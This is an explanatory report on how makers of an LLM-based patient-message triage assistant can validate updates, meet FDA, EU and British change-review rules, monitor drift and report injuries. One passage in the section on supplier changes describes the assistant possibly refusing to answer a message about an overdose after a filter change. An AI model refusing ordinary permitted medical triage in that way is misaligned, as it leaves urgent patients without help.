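Only the cases where the versions differ affect the comparison. If the new version fixes f errors and makes b new ones in n cases, the change in accuracy and its approximate 95% interval are

(f − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(f + b − (f − b)²/n) / n

Across all cases, the gain is 1 point, from 90% to 91%, with an interval from about −0.6 to +2.6. The worst plausible result is a loss of 0.6 points, so the new version passes. Testing both versions on the same cases makes the interval much narrower. If each version were tested on a separate set of cases, the company would need about 2,500 cases in each set for the same precision.

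Accuracy on the urgent cases falls from 95% to 88%, a change of −7 points with an interval from about −13 to −1, so the new version fails by a wide margin. This loss doesn't show in the average because accuracy on the other 900 cases rose by 1.9 points. It would be even harder to see in a test set with the clinic's real mix of messages, where only 2% would be urgent and the average gain would be about 1.7 points.

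If the 7-point loss is real, the model will miss 240 urgent messages a year instead of 100. Under the earlier assumptions about nurses and delays, serious harms from delay would rise from 7 to about 17 a year. Nurses working alone would cause an estimated 16, so the update would eliminate the assistant's benefit even though it raises overall accuracy.

The company is making the claim, so it has to show that any loss is smaller than 2 points, and these data come nowhere near showing that. With only 11 changed cases, they don't prove a loss either, as the company might point out. If the two versions were equally good on urgent messages, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 would still occur about 6.5% of the time, and the formula is only rough for such small numbers.

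In fact, 100 urgent cases could hardly have shown it. Even with 6 errors fixed and 5 new ones, the interval would have run from −5.5 to +7.5. For an 80% chance of passing when the versions are equally good, the company needs roughly

7.84 × (share of cases on which the versions differ) / margin²

urgent cases. That is about 2,200 if they differ on 11% of cases, as here, and about 980 if they differ on 5%. The 1,000 urgent messages that the company collected for its original benchmark, if it has not used them for development, would therefore be enough for a modest update but too few for a large one.

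Other work on triage also shows that the system with the best average score can differ from the safest one. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) compared ways of sorting patients' messages by urgency. GPT-4o-mini with twelve examples in its prompt did not have the best average score, but it under-escalated least often (5.3%) and recognised 98.4% of the messages that needed at least urgent review. The systems trained on labelled messages placed 27% to 31% of cases at least two levels too low by the study's measure, while the four leading LLM set-ups never did. Before fine-tuning again, the clinic assistant's makers could check whether better examples in the prompt would achieve the same gain, though that change would need the same comparison.

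Testing each sub-claim separately makes a good new version more likely to fail at least one test. If it is truly as good as the old version on seven sub-claims, and each test has an 80% chance of showing this, it will pass all seven only about 21% of the time, assuming the results are independent. The company should use larger tests that each have about a 97% chance, which raises the chance of passing all seven to about 80%. Widening the margins would also make the tests easier to pass, but it would allow more harm.

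### Which earlier evidence carries over

The company does not have to validate the model from scratch after every update. Earlier evidence still applies if what was measured hasn't changed, or if a cheaper test shows that it has changed too little to matter.

| Earlier evidence | Does it still hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How often a delay causes serious harm | Yes, for the same mix of conditions | It depends on the illness, not the software |
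| How often nurses working alone miss urgent messages | Yes | They worked without the assistant |
| Patients can use the web form | Yes | The form is the same |
| Patients understand the reply | If length, wording and tone are similar | Fine-tuning can change all of them |
| The model's advice, consistency and handling of excluded messages | No | They depend directly on the weights |
| The LLM judge agrees with clinicians | Only after a check on new replies | The judge may score a new style differently |
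| Nurses catch 30% of the model's errors | If the new errors are as easy to notice | Nurses saw only the old version's errors |
| Patients are at least as safe as before | Only if all the links above hold | The study tested the old version |

The row on nurses is easy to overlook because the nurses are the same. In the worked example, 9 of the new version's 12 misses are messages that the old one got right. Nurses might catch more of these if the emergencies are obvious, or fewer if the new version explains its advice more persuasively. Clinicians can compare the two sets of errors when they review the changed answers. If the new errors look harder to notice, or if there are many more of them, the company should repeat the study in which nurses handle messages with real model errors.

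The clinical study showed that patients did well with the old version. If the new version's advice is no worse on any type of message that matters, patients understand its replies as well, and nurses correct it as often, then patients should do at least about as well with the new version. This inference is reasonable for an update that passes every comparison, perhaps with a shadow deployment to confirm that it behaves the same on current messages. It fails for the version in the worked example, which the company should not release. It is also weak for an update that changes what people do, such as one that makes the assistant ask follow-up questions, because the old study contains no evidence on how patients would answer them.

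The argument weakens further with each update, because every comparison allows a small loss. Suppose five updates in a row each lose 1.5 points on urgent messages. With enough test cases, each could pass a 2-point margin against the version before it, even though the last version is 7.5 points worse than the one in the clinical study. The company should therefore keep the version from that study and compare every update with it as well as with the previous version.

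## Deciding when a change needs new regulatory review

A new version of the clinic assistant may pass every comparison with the old one and still need the FDA's permission before clinics can use it. Suppose the agency authorised the assistant through a De Novo request, so that later changes follow the 510(k) rules. The company can then make a change under its own quality system and keep a record, make it under a change plan the FDA has already authorised, or send the agency a new submission.

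The FDA has not decided what level of review each type of change to a generative AI device needs. According to Arnold & Porter, the options in its discussion paper range from a record in the maker's quality system to authorisation before the change is released. For now, makers have to apply the general rule for devices.

### The US test

The FDA's clearance letter to UpDoc, the insulin software company, states that a maker needs a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to the intended use, or any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A maker that skips a required submission is selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which is illegal. Even if a change needs no submission, the maker must review, approve and document it.

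The word "could" means that the company has to judge the risk of a change before it has test results, which then confirm or refute that judgement. The letter refers makers to FDA guidance on software changes, whose criteria include whether a change creates a new risk of significant harm, needs a new safety measure, or could significantly affect clinical performance. An improvement can also require a submission, since halving the number of missed emergencies would significantly affect effectiveness. The company should compare the new version with the last one the FDA reviewed, because small changes can be significant together.

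The table applies the rule to four kinds of change. The entries are inferences, not FDA decisions.

| Change | Could probably stay within the quality system | Probably needs a submission |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions to the model | Put the level of care in the first line of the reply | Recommend self-care for any fever below 39°C |
| New retrieval documents | Updated addresses of urgent-care centres | A protocol for children, who are outside the intended use |
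| Fine-tuning | Very little | Training on 5,000 new messages |
| A different foundation model | Almost nothing | Another firm's model, or the same firm's next one |

The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it needs new review, because one line of instructions can alter the advice given to thousands of patients and a long list of addresses may not alter any. Even the instruction about layout could change some advice, since an LLM's output depends on its whole input. The company should therefore run its comparison tests on changes in the left column too.

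If the assistant retrieves protocols that clinics can add themselves, a clinic that uploads a new headache protocol changes how the assistant behaves, and the company may not know. The company could require its own staff to approve each document, or let clinics add only facts such as opening hours.

A significant effect on safety is hard to rule out after fine-tuning, because a version that is better on average can be much worse at recognising emergencies. It is even harder to rule out with a new foundation model, which may refuse different requests, make different errors and explain them more persuasively.

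### Authorising changes in advance

The FDA reviews a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as part of a marketing submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its current guidance for AI devices, recommends three parts. For the clinic assistant, they might look like this:

1. **Description of Modifications.** The company will fine-tune the model at most twice a year on messages with nurse-approved advice. The foundation model, the three levels of care and the intended patients stay the same.
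2. **Modification Protocol.** This describes how the company will develop, validate and release each version. It covers who checks the training data, which tests the model must pass and by what margin, when nurses must test it again, and how clinics can return to the old version.
3. **Impact Assessment.** This sets out the benefits and risks of each change and how the protocol controls them. Fine-tuning might reduce needless visits but make the model worse at understanding patients with limited English, so the protocol has to test that group separately.

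The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says the maker must implement the changes exactly as the plan prescribes, and that deviations and changes outside the plan still require a new submission. The FDA's letter to UpDoc is less strict, requiring a new submission for a deviation only if the result meets the ordinary test, for example because it could significantly affect safety.

A plan should also limit how many versions the company can test for each update. If a version's true loss on urgent messages equals the margin, it has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the company trains ten such versions and tests each on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. The protocol could allow two attempts per update and require the company to record the failures.

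### UpDoc's plan

The FDA cleared UpDoc's software together with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA's decision summary describes in some detail. The decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five. The company's summary also gives five, so "six" is probably a mistake.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | The target range for fasting glucose; the highest dose a clinician can set; which symptoms count as low blood sugar |
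| Insulin references | Newly approved insulins; dose ranges that follow updated guidelines |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting; sliding scales |
| Interface | Spanish or Mandarin; a new layout for the clinician's portal |
| Data inputs | Readings from Apple HealthKit or a new glucose monitor; voice commands |

Every change must pass all the automated tests. Dosing logic must stay deterministic, and imported data must match manually entered values exactly, with no errors in converting units. Experts also review each change, and the company tests it with users when the risk justifies it. The company then tells users what it has changed in the app, the portal and the instructions.

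Requiring a 100% pass rate suits simple software such as a calculator, but not an LLM. An LLM that gives the right advice on 99.9% of messages would have only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 test messages without an error. A company that promised a 100% pass rate for such a model would have to reject good versions or choose very easy tests.

Some of UpDoc's permitted changes are more significant than their category names suggest. The software locks or changes the dose when a patient reports certain symptoms, so redefining those symptoms could affect when this happens. The FDA's summary lists carbohydrate counting as an added dosing feature, while the company's summary refers to expanding existing options "within the cleared dosing logic". The public documents do not give enough detail to show where the limit on permitted changes lies.

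None of the plan's categories mentions retraining or replacing a language model. If UpDoc's conversation service uses one, as the company says, replacing it appears to fall outside the plan. The company has committed to evaluating whether any such change needs a new submission. It could argue that the dosing rules are unaffected, but a new model might record more spoken glucose readings incorrectly. Adding Mandarin raises a similar problem because it involves more than translating the buttons, which is an interface change. The model would also have to process symptoms that patients describe in Mandarin, which is a new task.

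### Could a plan cover fine-tuning?

Hall Render reports that the FDA acknowledges generative changes may be difficult to specify fully in advance. This is the main objection to using a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for fine-tuning. The company can precisely describe the data, training steps and tests, but not what the resulting model will write.

This hardly matters for software that marks fractures on X-rays, because a good accuracy test covers nearly everything a retrained version could do differently. Much the same is true of the clinic assistant's choice among three levels of care. It matters more for the assistant's written reason, because a new version could start naming diseases or reassuring patients in ways that no test covers.

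One partial solution the FDA is considering is to use the tests from before authorisation as a baseline and repeat them after each change. This would catch damage to any tested ability, including those unrelated to the new training data. However, each round needs new cases, so the plan would have to specify how to collect cases of equal difficulty, and such a method is harder to check than a fixed test set.

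The company could also make the change easier to limit by using one model to choose the level of care and another to write the reason, and putting only the first in the plan. Clinicians would still need to read some replies, because the second model, even unchanged, might produce a convincing reason for a wrong level.

A PCCP therefore seems plausible for repeatedly fine-tuning the same foundation model on the same kind of data, where the output that matters has a few fixed values. It seems much less suitable for replacing the foundation model. If the plan were only "we will switch to a better model if it passes our tests", the FDA would be approving a product that does not exist yet. Lenz thinks that PCCPs could help with generative devices but that the quality-system rules may also need updating. Those rules require verification when a maker changes the design, but a generative device's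 performance may drift without any distinct change.

### When the supplier changes the model

If the clinic assistant's model runs on its supplier's computers, the supplier can change the assistant without the company doing anything. Besides releasing a new version of the model, the supplier may adjust its content policies or the filters around the model, and either adjustment could make the assistant refuse to answer a message about an overdose.

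The company should first protect itself by fixing the model version. Each request names one exact version, and the software stops if the supplier returns another. The contract should forbid changes to that version, including its filters, or at least require notice of them. Hall Render also suggests audit rights, commitments on service and incidents, and a contingency plan. If a small company lacks the bargaining power to get all these terms, it should consider a supplier that will agree to them or a model it can run itself.

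Repeated tests can detect changes that the supplier does not announce. In October 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether running a performance test every night would be enough. The agency's 2026 paper seeks public comment on the wider problem but does not endorse that solution. Suppose two runs of the unchanged assistant on the same 200 messages normally give different advice on about 10 of them. If the company tests nightly and sets an alarm for 20 or more differences, it will get about one false alarm a year, assuming differences occur independently across messages. An update that raises the expected number of differences to 22 will have about a 70% chance of triggering the alarm on the first night.

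By then the clinic may have received up to a day's messages, about 270, including five or six urgent ones. An update that affected only a rare emergency might never set off the alarm. The test also doesn't show whether a difference is harmful, so the company needs a rule for what to do when it detects one. The company could switch off the assistant and let nurses read messages unaided until the full comparison is done.

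Suppliers also withdraw old versions, which forces a company to change even if it doesn't want to. Suppose the company needs four months to fine-tune and test a replacement, and two more to study it with nurses. The FDA received UpDoc's 510(k) on 29 September 2025 and cleared it 85 days later, so a similar review would bring the total to about nine months. If the supplier gave six months' notice, clinics would be without the assistant for three months. The contract should therefore guarantee at least a year's notice.

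A company that holds a copy of the model's weights avoids this deadline if its licence lets it keep using them. But it has to secure and maintain the system itself, and it may eventually be running a much weaker model than its competitors use. Replacing the model would still require the same review, but the company could choose when to do it.

### Master files on foundation models

The company and the FDA may both know little about the model the assistant is built on. The FDA's paper suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, which would extend an existing programme. The model's supplier would send confidential information directly to the FDA, and a device maker could refer to it in a submission with the supplier's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the arrangement to drug regulation in an interview with MedTech Dive. The maker of a gel capsule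 may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug company, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess the drug.

A file might contain:

- the model's architecture, where its training data came from and the uses it supports
- its known limitations and failures, especially in health care
- its results on medical benchmarks, including results for different patient groups
- its safety filters, whether it keeps logs that an auditor could check, and the supplier's commitments to announce updates

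Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, so the main benefit is efficiency. Reviewers could use the same information for every device built on a model, and device makers would not have to supply facts they may not have, as Wilson Sonsini points out.

The FDA concedes that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the scheme useful. Medical devices are probably a small part of most suppliers' business. A supplier would have to prepare the file, keep it up to date for each new model and trust the agency with trade secrets. A promise to announce updates could also slow its releases. Innolitics, however, thinks suppliers could use such disclosures to attract medical customers. This might work if device makers started choosing models partly by how easily they could get a device through review.

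The capsule comparison is also weak because a capsule's recipe may stay the same for years, while a supplier may replace its model several times in that period. The file goes to the FDA, so the maker may never see it. A reviewer could learn from it that the training data contained a public benchmark, but the maker still could not allow for that in its own tests.

By contrast, the EU's AI Act legally requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations, and to keep it up to date. Some open-source models are exempt. The requirement applies directly to the supplier, but it covers less than the FDA's list and does not oblige the supplier to keep an old version running.

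### The EU and Great Britain

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer with a quality system certified by a notified body must tell that body about any planned substantial change to the system or to the range of devices it covers. For devices in the highest risk classes, the notified body must also approve changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use.

In EU device law, "significant change" has a narrower meaning that concerns older devices that makers may still sell under the previous directives for a transitional period. A device loses that right if its design or intended purpose changes significantly, and a changed algorithm is one example in EU guidance. A new LLM product would not qualify for this transition. Judging by the guidance, though, a notified body is unlikely to treat fine-tuning as routine maintenance.

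The AI Act uses a third term, "substantial modification". It means a change after launch that the maker did not plan for in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. A high-risk system changed in this way needs a new assessment. Planned changes fall outside the definition, so a maker that describes its future fine-tuning in the first assessment gets something like a PCCP.

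That exception applies only to the AI Act, so the same update may still need a notified body's approval under the device rules. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed amending those rules to let makers and notified bodies agree on change plans in advance. The European Parliament and the Council must adopt the proposal before a maker can rely on it.

Under Great Britain's 2002 Regulations, a manufacturer that holds a certificate from an approved body must report substantial changes to that body, which is the British equivalent of a notified body. No outside body reviews changes to self-certified devices in the lowest risk class. A company could therefore replace the foundation model in a self-certified LLM product on its own judgement, although it would have to update its technical file and the product would still have to meet the safety requirements. The same replacement would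 probably need a submission in the United States and a notified body's involvement in the EU.

The 2002 Regulations predate PCCPs. In 2023 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published joint principles for such plans, including that they be bounded and based on evidence, but the principles are not legally binding. Great Britain also accepts many devices with the EU's CE mark, so a notified body may have reviewed changes to a product used in a British clinic.

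A company that sells the assistant in all three markets may get approval for the same update at different times. If the notified body agrees in March and the FDA in September, the company can hold the update back everywhere or run two versions for six months. Running two versions gives European patients the improvement sooner, but the company has to keep both versions of the foundation model available and know which version each patient's advice came from.

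## Monitoring the device in use

The clinic assistant can become less safe even if nobody changes its model, instructions or documents. Suppose a clinic closes its phone line for symptoms and sends everyone to the website. People who would have phoned about chest pain now write instead, and the share of messages that are urgent rises from 2% to 4%. The model still misses 5% of urgent messages, so its test scores stay the same. But it now misses 200 urgent messages a year instead of 100. Based on the other figures in the hazard table, about 14 patients a year would suffer serious harm instead of 7.

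Other changes make the advice itself worse. A new guideline may call for same-day care where the model still recommends an appointment next week. The clinic may take over another clinic's patients, who are older and describe their symptoms differently. Nurses may also check the advice less. If they catch 10% of the model's errors instead of 30%, serious harms from delay rise from 7 to 9 a year.

In a 2025 request for comments, the FDA said drift can be caused by changes in clinical practice, patients, data inputs and health care infrastructure, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. The agency added that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks do not effectively predict how a device will behave as conditions change.

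### Three ways to watch for problems

Crowell & Moring lists three components of monitoring from the FDA's 2026 discussion paper: repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift.

Repeating the benchmarks can reveal a change in the product, such as an unannounced update from the model's supplier, but not a change in the clinic, because the test messages stay the same. The results can even mislead after a new guideline, since the assistant still gets full marks for repeating the old advice in the answer key. Clinicians therefore have to keep the key up to date.

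*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, from the US health policy organisation Paragon Health Institute, proposes reusing the maker's original test data and testing less often as a device proves stable. This is cheap and doesn't require the maker to see patients' records. But past stability gives little assurance if a supplier can change the model at any time. Paragon recommends the method for devices whose design makes them predictable. For devices whose design makes their output vary, it recommends collecting data on errors and safety events from clinical use.

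Clinicians who review real messages can notice new kinds of patients and outdated advice, but they cannot see what a patient left out and rarely learn what happened afterwards. They also need to see the message the nurse finally sent. Without it, they can tell how often the model errs but not how often its errors reach patients.

Drift monitoring tracks figures such as message length, the share of messages recommended each level of care, and how often nurses change the advice. Software can do this every day, but the figures are hard to interpret because, with about 8,300 messages a month, even a harmless change can be statistically significant. If 7% of messages normally get a recommendation of urgent care, a rise to 7.6% in one month is outside the usual range, and a flu season could easily cause that.

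A change in a figure can also have opposite explanations. If nurses used to change 6% of recommendations and now change 3%, either the model has improved or the nurses are checking less. The clinic could find out which by hiding the model's advice on a random 2% of messages until the nurse has chosen a level. If nurses still disagree with the model on 6% of those messages, the model has probably not improved.

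Some problems are too rare for one clinic to notice. An error that occurs once in 100,000 messages would appear about once a year at this clinic, but about 20 times a year across 20 clinics of the same size. Paragon suggests that health systems using the same device contribute summary data to a shared registry, without exchanging individual records. A clinic with unusually poor results could also learn from the registry that the cause is local, such as a new work schedule.

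### How many replies to review

Suppose 1% of the assistant's replies contain an error that could harm a patient, counting the written reason as well as the level of care. The rate then rises to 3%, which adds about 167 harmful errors a month. If clinicians review n random replies and raise an alarm when they find at least a errors, the chance of an alarm at error rate p is

P(alarm) = 1 − Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from 0 to a − 1

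where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n.

| Replies reviewed each month | Alarm at | False alarms, at 1% | Rise caught, at 3% | Average wait for an alarm after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 errors | About 2% of months | About 55% of months | 1.8 months |
| 600 | 12 errors | About 2% of months | About 95% of months | 1.1 months |

If clinicians review 200 replies a month, they have about a 9% chance of missing the rise three months in a row. At three minutes per reply, this review takes 10 hours of their time a month, and the larger one takes 30.

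These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every harmful error. If they recognise only 70%, the smaller review catches the rise in about 25% of months. Lowering the alarm threshold to 5 errors brings this back to about 41% while keeping false alarms below 2%. The company should therefore have the same kind of reviewers measure the normal rate before setting the threshold.

Missed emergencies are harder to monitor because a random sample of 200 replies contains only about four urgent messages. If the model starts to miss 15% of urgent messages instead of 5%, an alarm set at two missed emergencies would catch the change in about 12% of months. The company could instead use software to select the 1,000 messages a month that look most urgent, and sample 200 of those. If the 1,000 include 150 of the month's 167 urgent messages, an alarm set at five missed emergencies would catch the change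 in about 47% of months, with false alarms still near 2%. The true detection rate is probably lower than 47%, because the software may miss the same oddly worded messages as the model.

### Automated monitors

The FDA is asking whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, according to Innolitics. An LLM can read all 1,920 replies in a week. With the accuracy assumed earlier for the LLM judge (80% of harmful replies caught, 2% of good ones wrongly flagged), it would flag about 53 of them if 1% are harmful and about 83 if 3% are. An alarm set at 69 flags a week would catch a rise from 1% to 3% in about 95% of weeks, and would go off falsely in about 2% of weeks when the rate is still 1%. Clinicians reviewing 600 replies a month would take much longer to detect the rise.

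The calculation fails if the monitor doesn't detect the new errors. If patients start asking about a medicine that neither the assistant nor the monitor has information on, the rate of harmful answers can triple while the number of flags stays the same. According to the minutes of the FDA's November 2024 advisory meeting, Dr. Badano of the agency's device centre said automated evaluation was useful but needed careful oversight, for instance to prevent leakage between models.

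At the same meeting, Innolitics proposed that an advanced model write test cases suited to each site, that software determine the right answers, and that the maker compare these with the device's outputs every night. The consultancy suggested that engineers and radiologists audit the automated grader against acceptance rates above 95%, and that another advanced model check its work. But about 99% of ordinary replies are harmless, so a monitor that approved all of them would also pass.

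The makers of the clinic assistant should validate the monitor the same way they validate the LLM judge, and include in the test harmful replies that an earlier version of the monitor missed. They can add copies of these replies to the monitor's daily input without sending them to patients. Clinicians also need to read a random sample of the replies that the monitor passed, because reading only the flagged ones would never reveal a new kind of error.

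### Reporting injuries

In the United States, a manufacturer must report to the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals and certain other facilities must report within ten working days. They report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries normally just to the manufacturer. Doctors' offices are exempt, so many clinics that use the assistant may have no legal duty to report, and the manufacturer should make reporting a condition of the contract.

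A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The device counts as contributing to harm that results from user error, so the company cannot leave out a case just because the nurse approved the advice.

What counts as a malfunction is less clear. The rule defines it as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If the specification allows the assistant to miss up to 5% of urgent messages, the company might argue that a single missed stroke is within specification. That argument would keep the most useful near misses out of the reports. A cautious company would decide before launch which individual errors it will treat as malfunctions, even if the overall miss rate is within specification.

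Advice is also much harder to connect to an injury than a broken part, because a patient treated late looks like any other late case. Patients may not know that software was involved. "We have no idea where [AI is] being applied in our care," Cordovano, a patient speaker, told the FDA's advisory committee, as MedTech Dive reported. She cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to be told. The clinic could look for harm itself by checking each month which patients went to hospital within a week of being advised to stay at home. A clinician could then read those messages.

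Reports about older AI devices show how little the reporting system captures. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, just over one per device on average, and a few products accounted for most of them. *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (Handley et al., 2024) reviewed 429 reports and found that 108 might involve the AI, while another 148 contained too little information to tell. With about a third of those reports this vague, a low count is weak evidence that injuries are rare. It is even weaker evidence about LLMs, since the FDA had not authorised any generative device by then.

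The public record also has gaps. Paragon points out that the FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting programme kept many adverse events out of public view until 2019.

The EU's device rules are somewhat better suited to drift. A manufacturer must report serious incidents, and also any statistically significant increase in less serious ones that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. It could therefore have to report a rise in errors before it can prove that any one of them injured a patient.

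### When an alarm sounds

The company should decide before launch who can restrict the assistant and what action each kind of alarm will trigger. Returning to the previous version after an alarm only helps if the new version caused the problem.

| Finding | First response | Would the previous version help? |
|---|---|---|
| More missed emergencies since an update | Return to the previous version | Yes, if it is still available |
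| Outdated advice after a new guideline | Send messages on that subject straight to a nurse | No, it learned the same guideline |
| Poor advice to a new group of patients | Have nurses handle that group unaided | Probably not |
| Nurses checking less carefully | Hide the advice until the nurse has chosen a level | No |
| A death that may be linked to the advice | Stop giving advice on similar messages, investigate and report | Only if its advice differs |

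Switching off the assistant altogether can also harm patients. By the earlier estimates, 7.5 patients a year suffer serious harm with the assistant and 16 without it, so switching it off for two weeks over a false alarm would cause about 0.3 additional serious harms. If the model really has started to miss 15% of urgent messages, about 21.5 patients a year would suffer serious harm with the assistant, and the clinic should switch it off until the company has a remedy. A partial restriction is often the best first step while clinicians check whether the alarm is real, which should take days rather than weeks.

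The company must also find the patients who already received bad advice. If reviewers find 8 harmful errors in 200 replies, there are probably about 330 among the month's 8,300 replies, but the clinic has identified only eight of the patients affected. An automated monitor can help search the remaining replies, starting with those where a phone call may still help the patient. The search is possible only if the company has kept each message, the advice, the model version that produced it and what the nurse sent.

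Under US law, correcting a device in use can count as a recall, even if no one returns it. A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must generally report this to the FDA within ten working days of starting. Rolling a model back to an earlier version for safety reasons could therefore be a reportable correction. Most recalls are voluntary, but the FDA can order one if there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death.

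### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

The FDA's paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty about benefit and risk at authorisation in return for stronger monitoring. Innolitics, a consultancy, makes the most enthusiastic case for this. It argues that a study before release covers only one version of the model and one group of patients, both fixed months before launch, and that the company has to pay for it before earning anything. Monitoring covers the patients who use the product and can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics helps companies get devices like these authorised, so it would benefit from the change, but it is right about what an early study can miss.

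Paragon also wants more monitoring, but in addition to review before release, which it considers necessary but not sufficient. It notes that the FDA can order some manufacturers to study a marketed device under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. But the agency has described that authority as limited and acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand such studies much. Former commissioner Robert Califf has said the FDA cannot monitor AI on its own.

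Lenz points out that the FDA's benefit-risk guidance already allows such a trade, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it. That seems understandable, because withdrawing a product that clinics depend on is much harder than refusing it would have been, and the company that has to look for failures loses money if it finds them.

The harm from waiting depends on what the company leaves untested. Suppose it skips the test on 1,000 urgent messages and launches a model that misses 15% of such messages, when it expected 5%. The test would have revealed the problem without hurting anyone. The targeted review of 200 replies a month would take about two months on average to reveal it. By then the additional errors would have caused about 2.5 serious harms at one clinic, or about 250 across 100 clinics unless the company reviewed many more replies as its sales grew.

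No test before launch can show whether nurses will still check the assistant's work carefully after a year, or how the assistant will handle an illness that does not exist yet. Leaving such questions until after launch is reasonable if the company starts with a few clinics and the FDA sets a deadline for the answers. The company should still run any test that needs only old messages and a panel of clinicians before launch.

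### Who answers for failures

According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is asking how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and standards bodies. The same dispute arose over its 2025 request. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted the agency to use its existing rules. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, the device makers' lobby, had already argued that those rules were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted them updated.

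Positions had changed little by October 2026:

- **Developers and other businesses.** The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks for controls after release in proportion to a device's risk. It also wants the rules to be workable for the health care providers that use the devices.
- **Hospitals.** The American Hospital Association (2025) had asked for risk-based standards for measuring devices in use, addressed to vendors and developers, and for help with the infrastructure this requires. It sent the FDA further recommendations on generative AI on 19 October 2026.
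- **Clinicians.** Provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools, reports Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.
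- **Patient groups.** The National Health Council, in its comments on the 2025 request, put patient safety, consistent performance and public trust first. Its members include leading patient organisations, but also drug and device businesses.

The providers' argument is strong when the model itself fails. Only the company can compare results across clinics, rerun old versions and change the software. A nurse with a hundred messages to answer cannot test an LLM. A rule that made her responsible for every error she approved would also give the company less reason to reduce errors.

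The argument is weaker for failures that begin in the clinic. If a clinic halves the time nurses have for each message, the company may be unable to prevent or even detect the resulting failures. The clinic should answer for that decision, as long as the company told it how much time per message the safety evidence depends on. The contract could require the clinic to report staffing changes and share the nurses' corrections, and require the company to suspend the assistant where the conditions behind the safety evidence no longer hold.

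Courts may divide the blame differently. Under the US learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer that has disclosed a device's risks may avoid some liability because a clinician chose to use it. Paragon argues that the rule would not protect makers of complex AI whose workings clinicians cannot assess. If courts agree, makers will have a financial reason to monitor their products closely, whatever the FDA decides.
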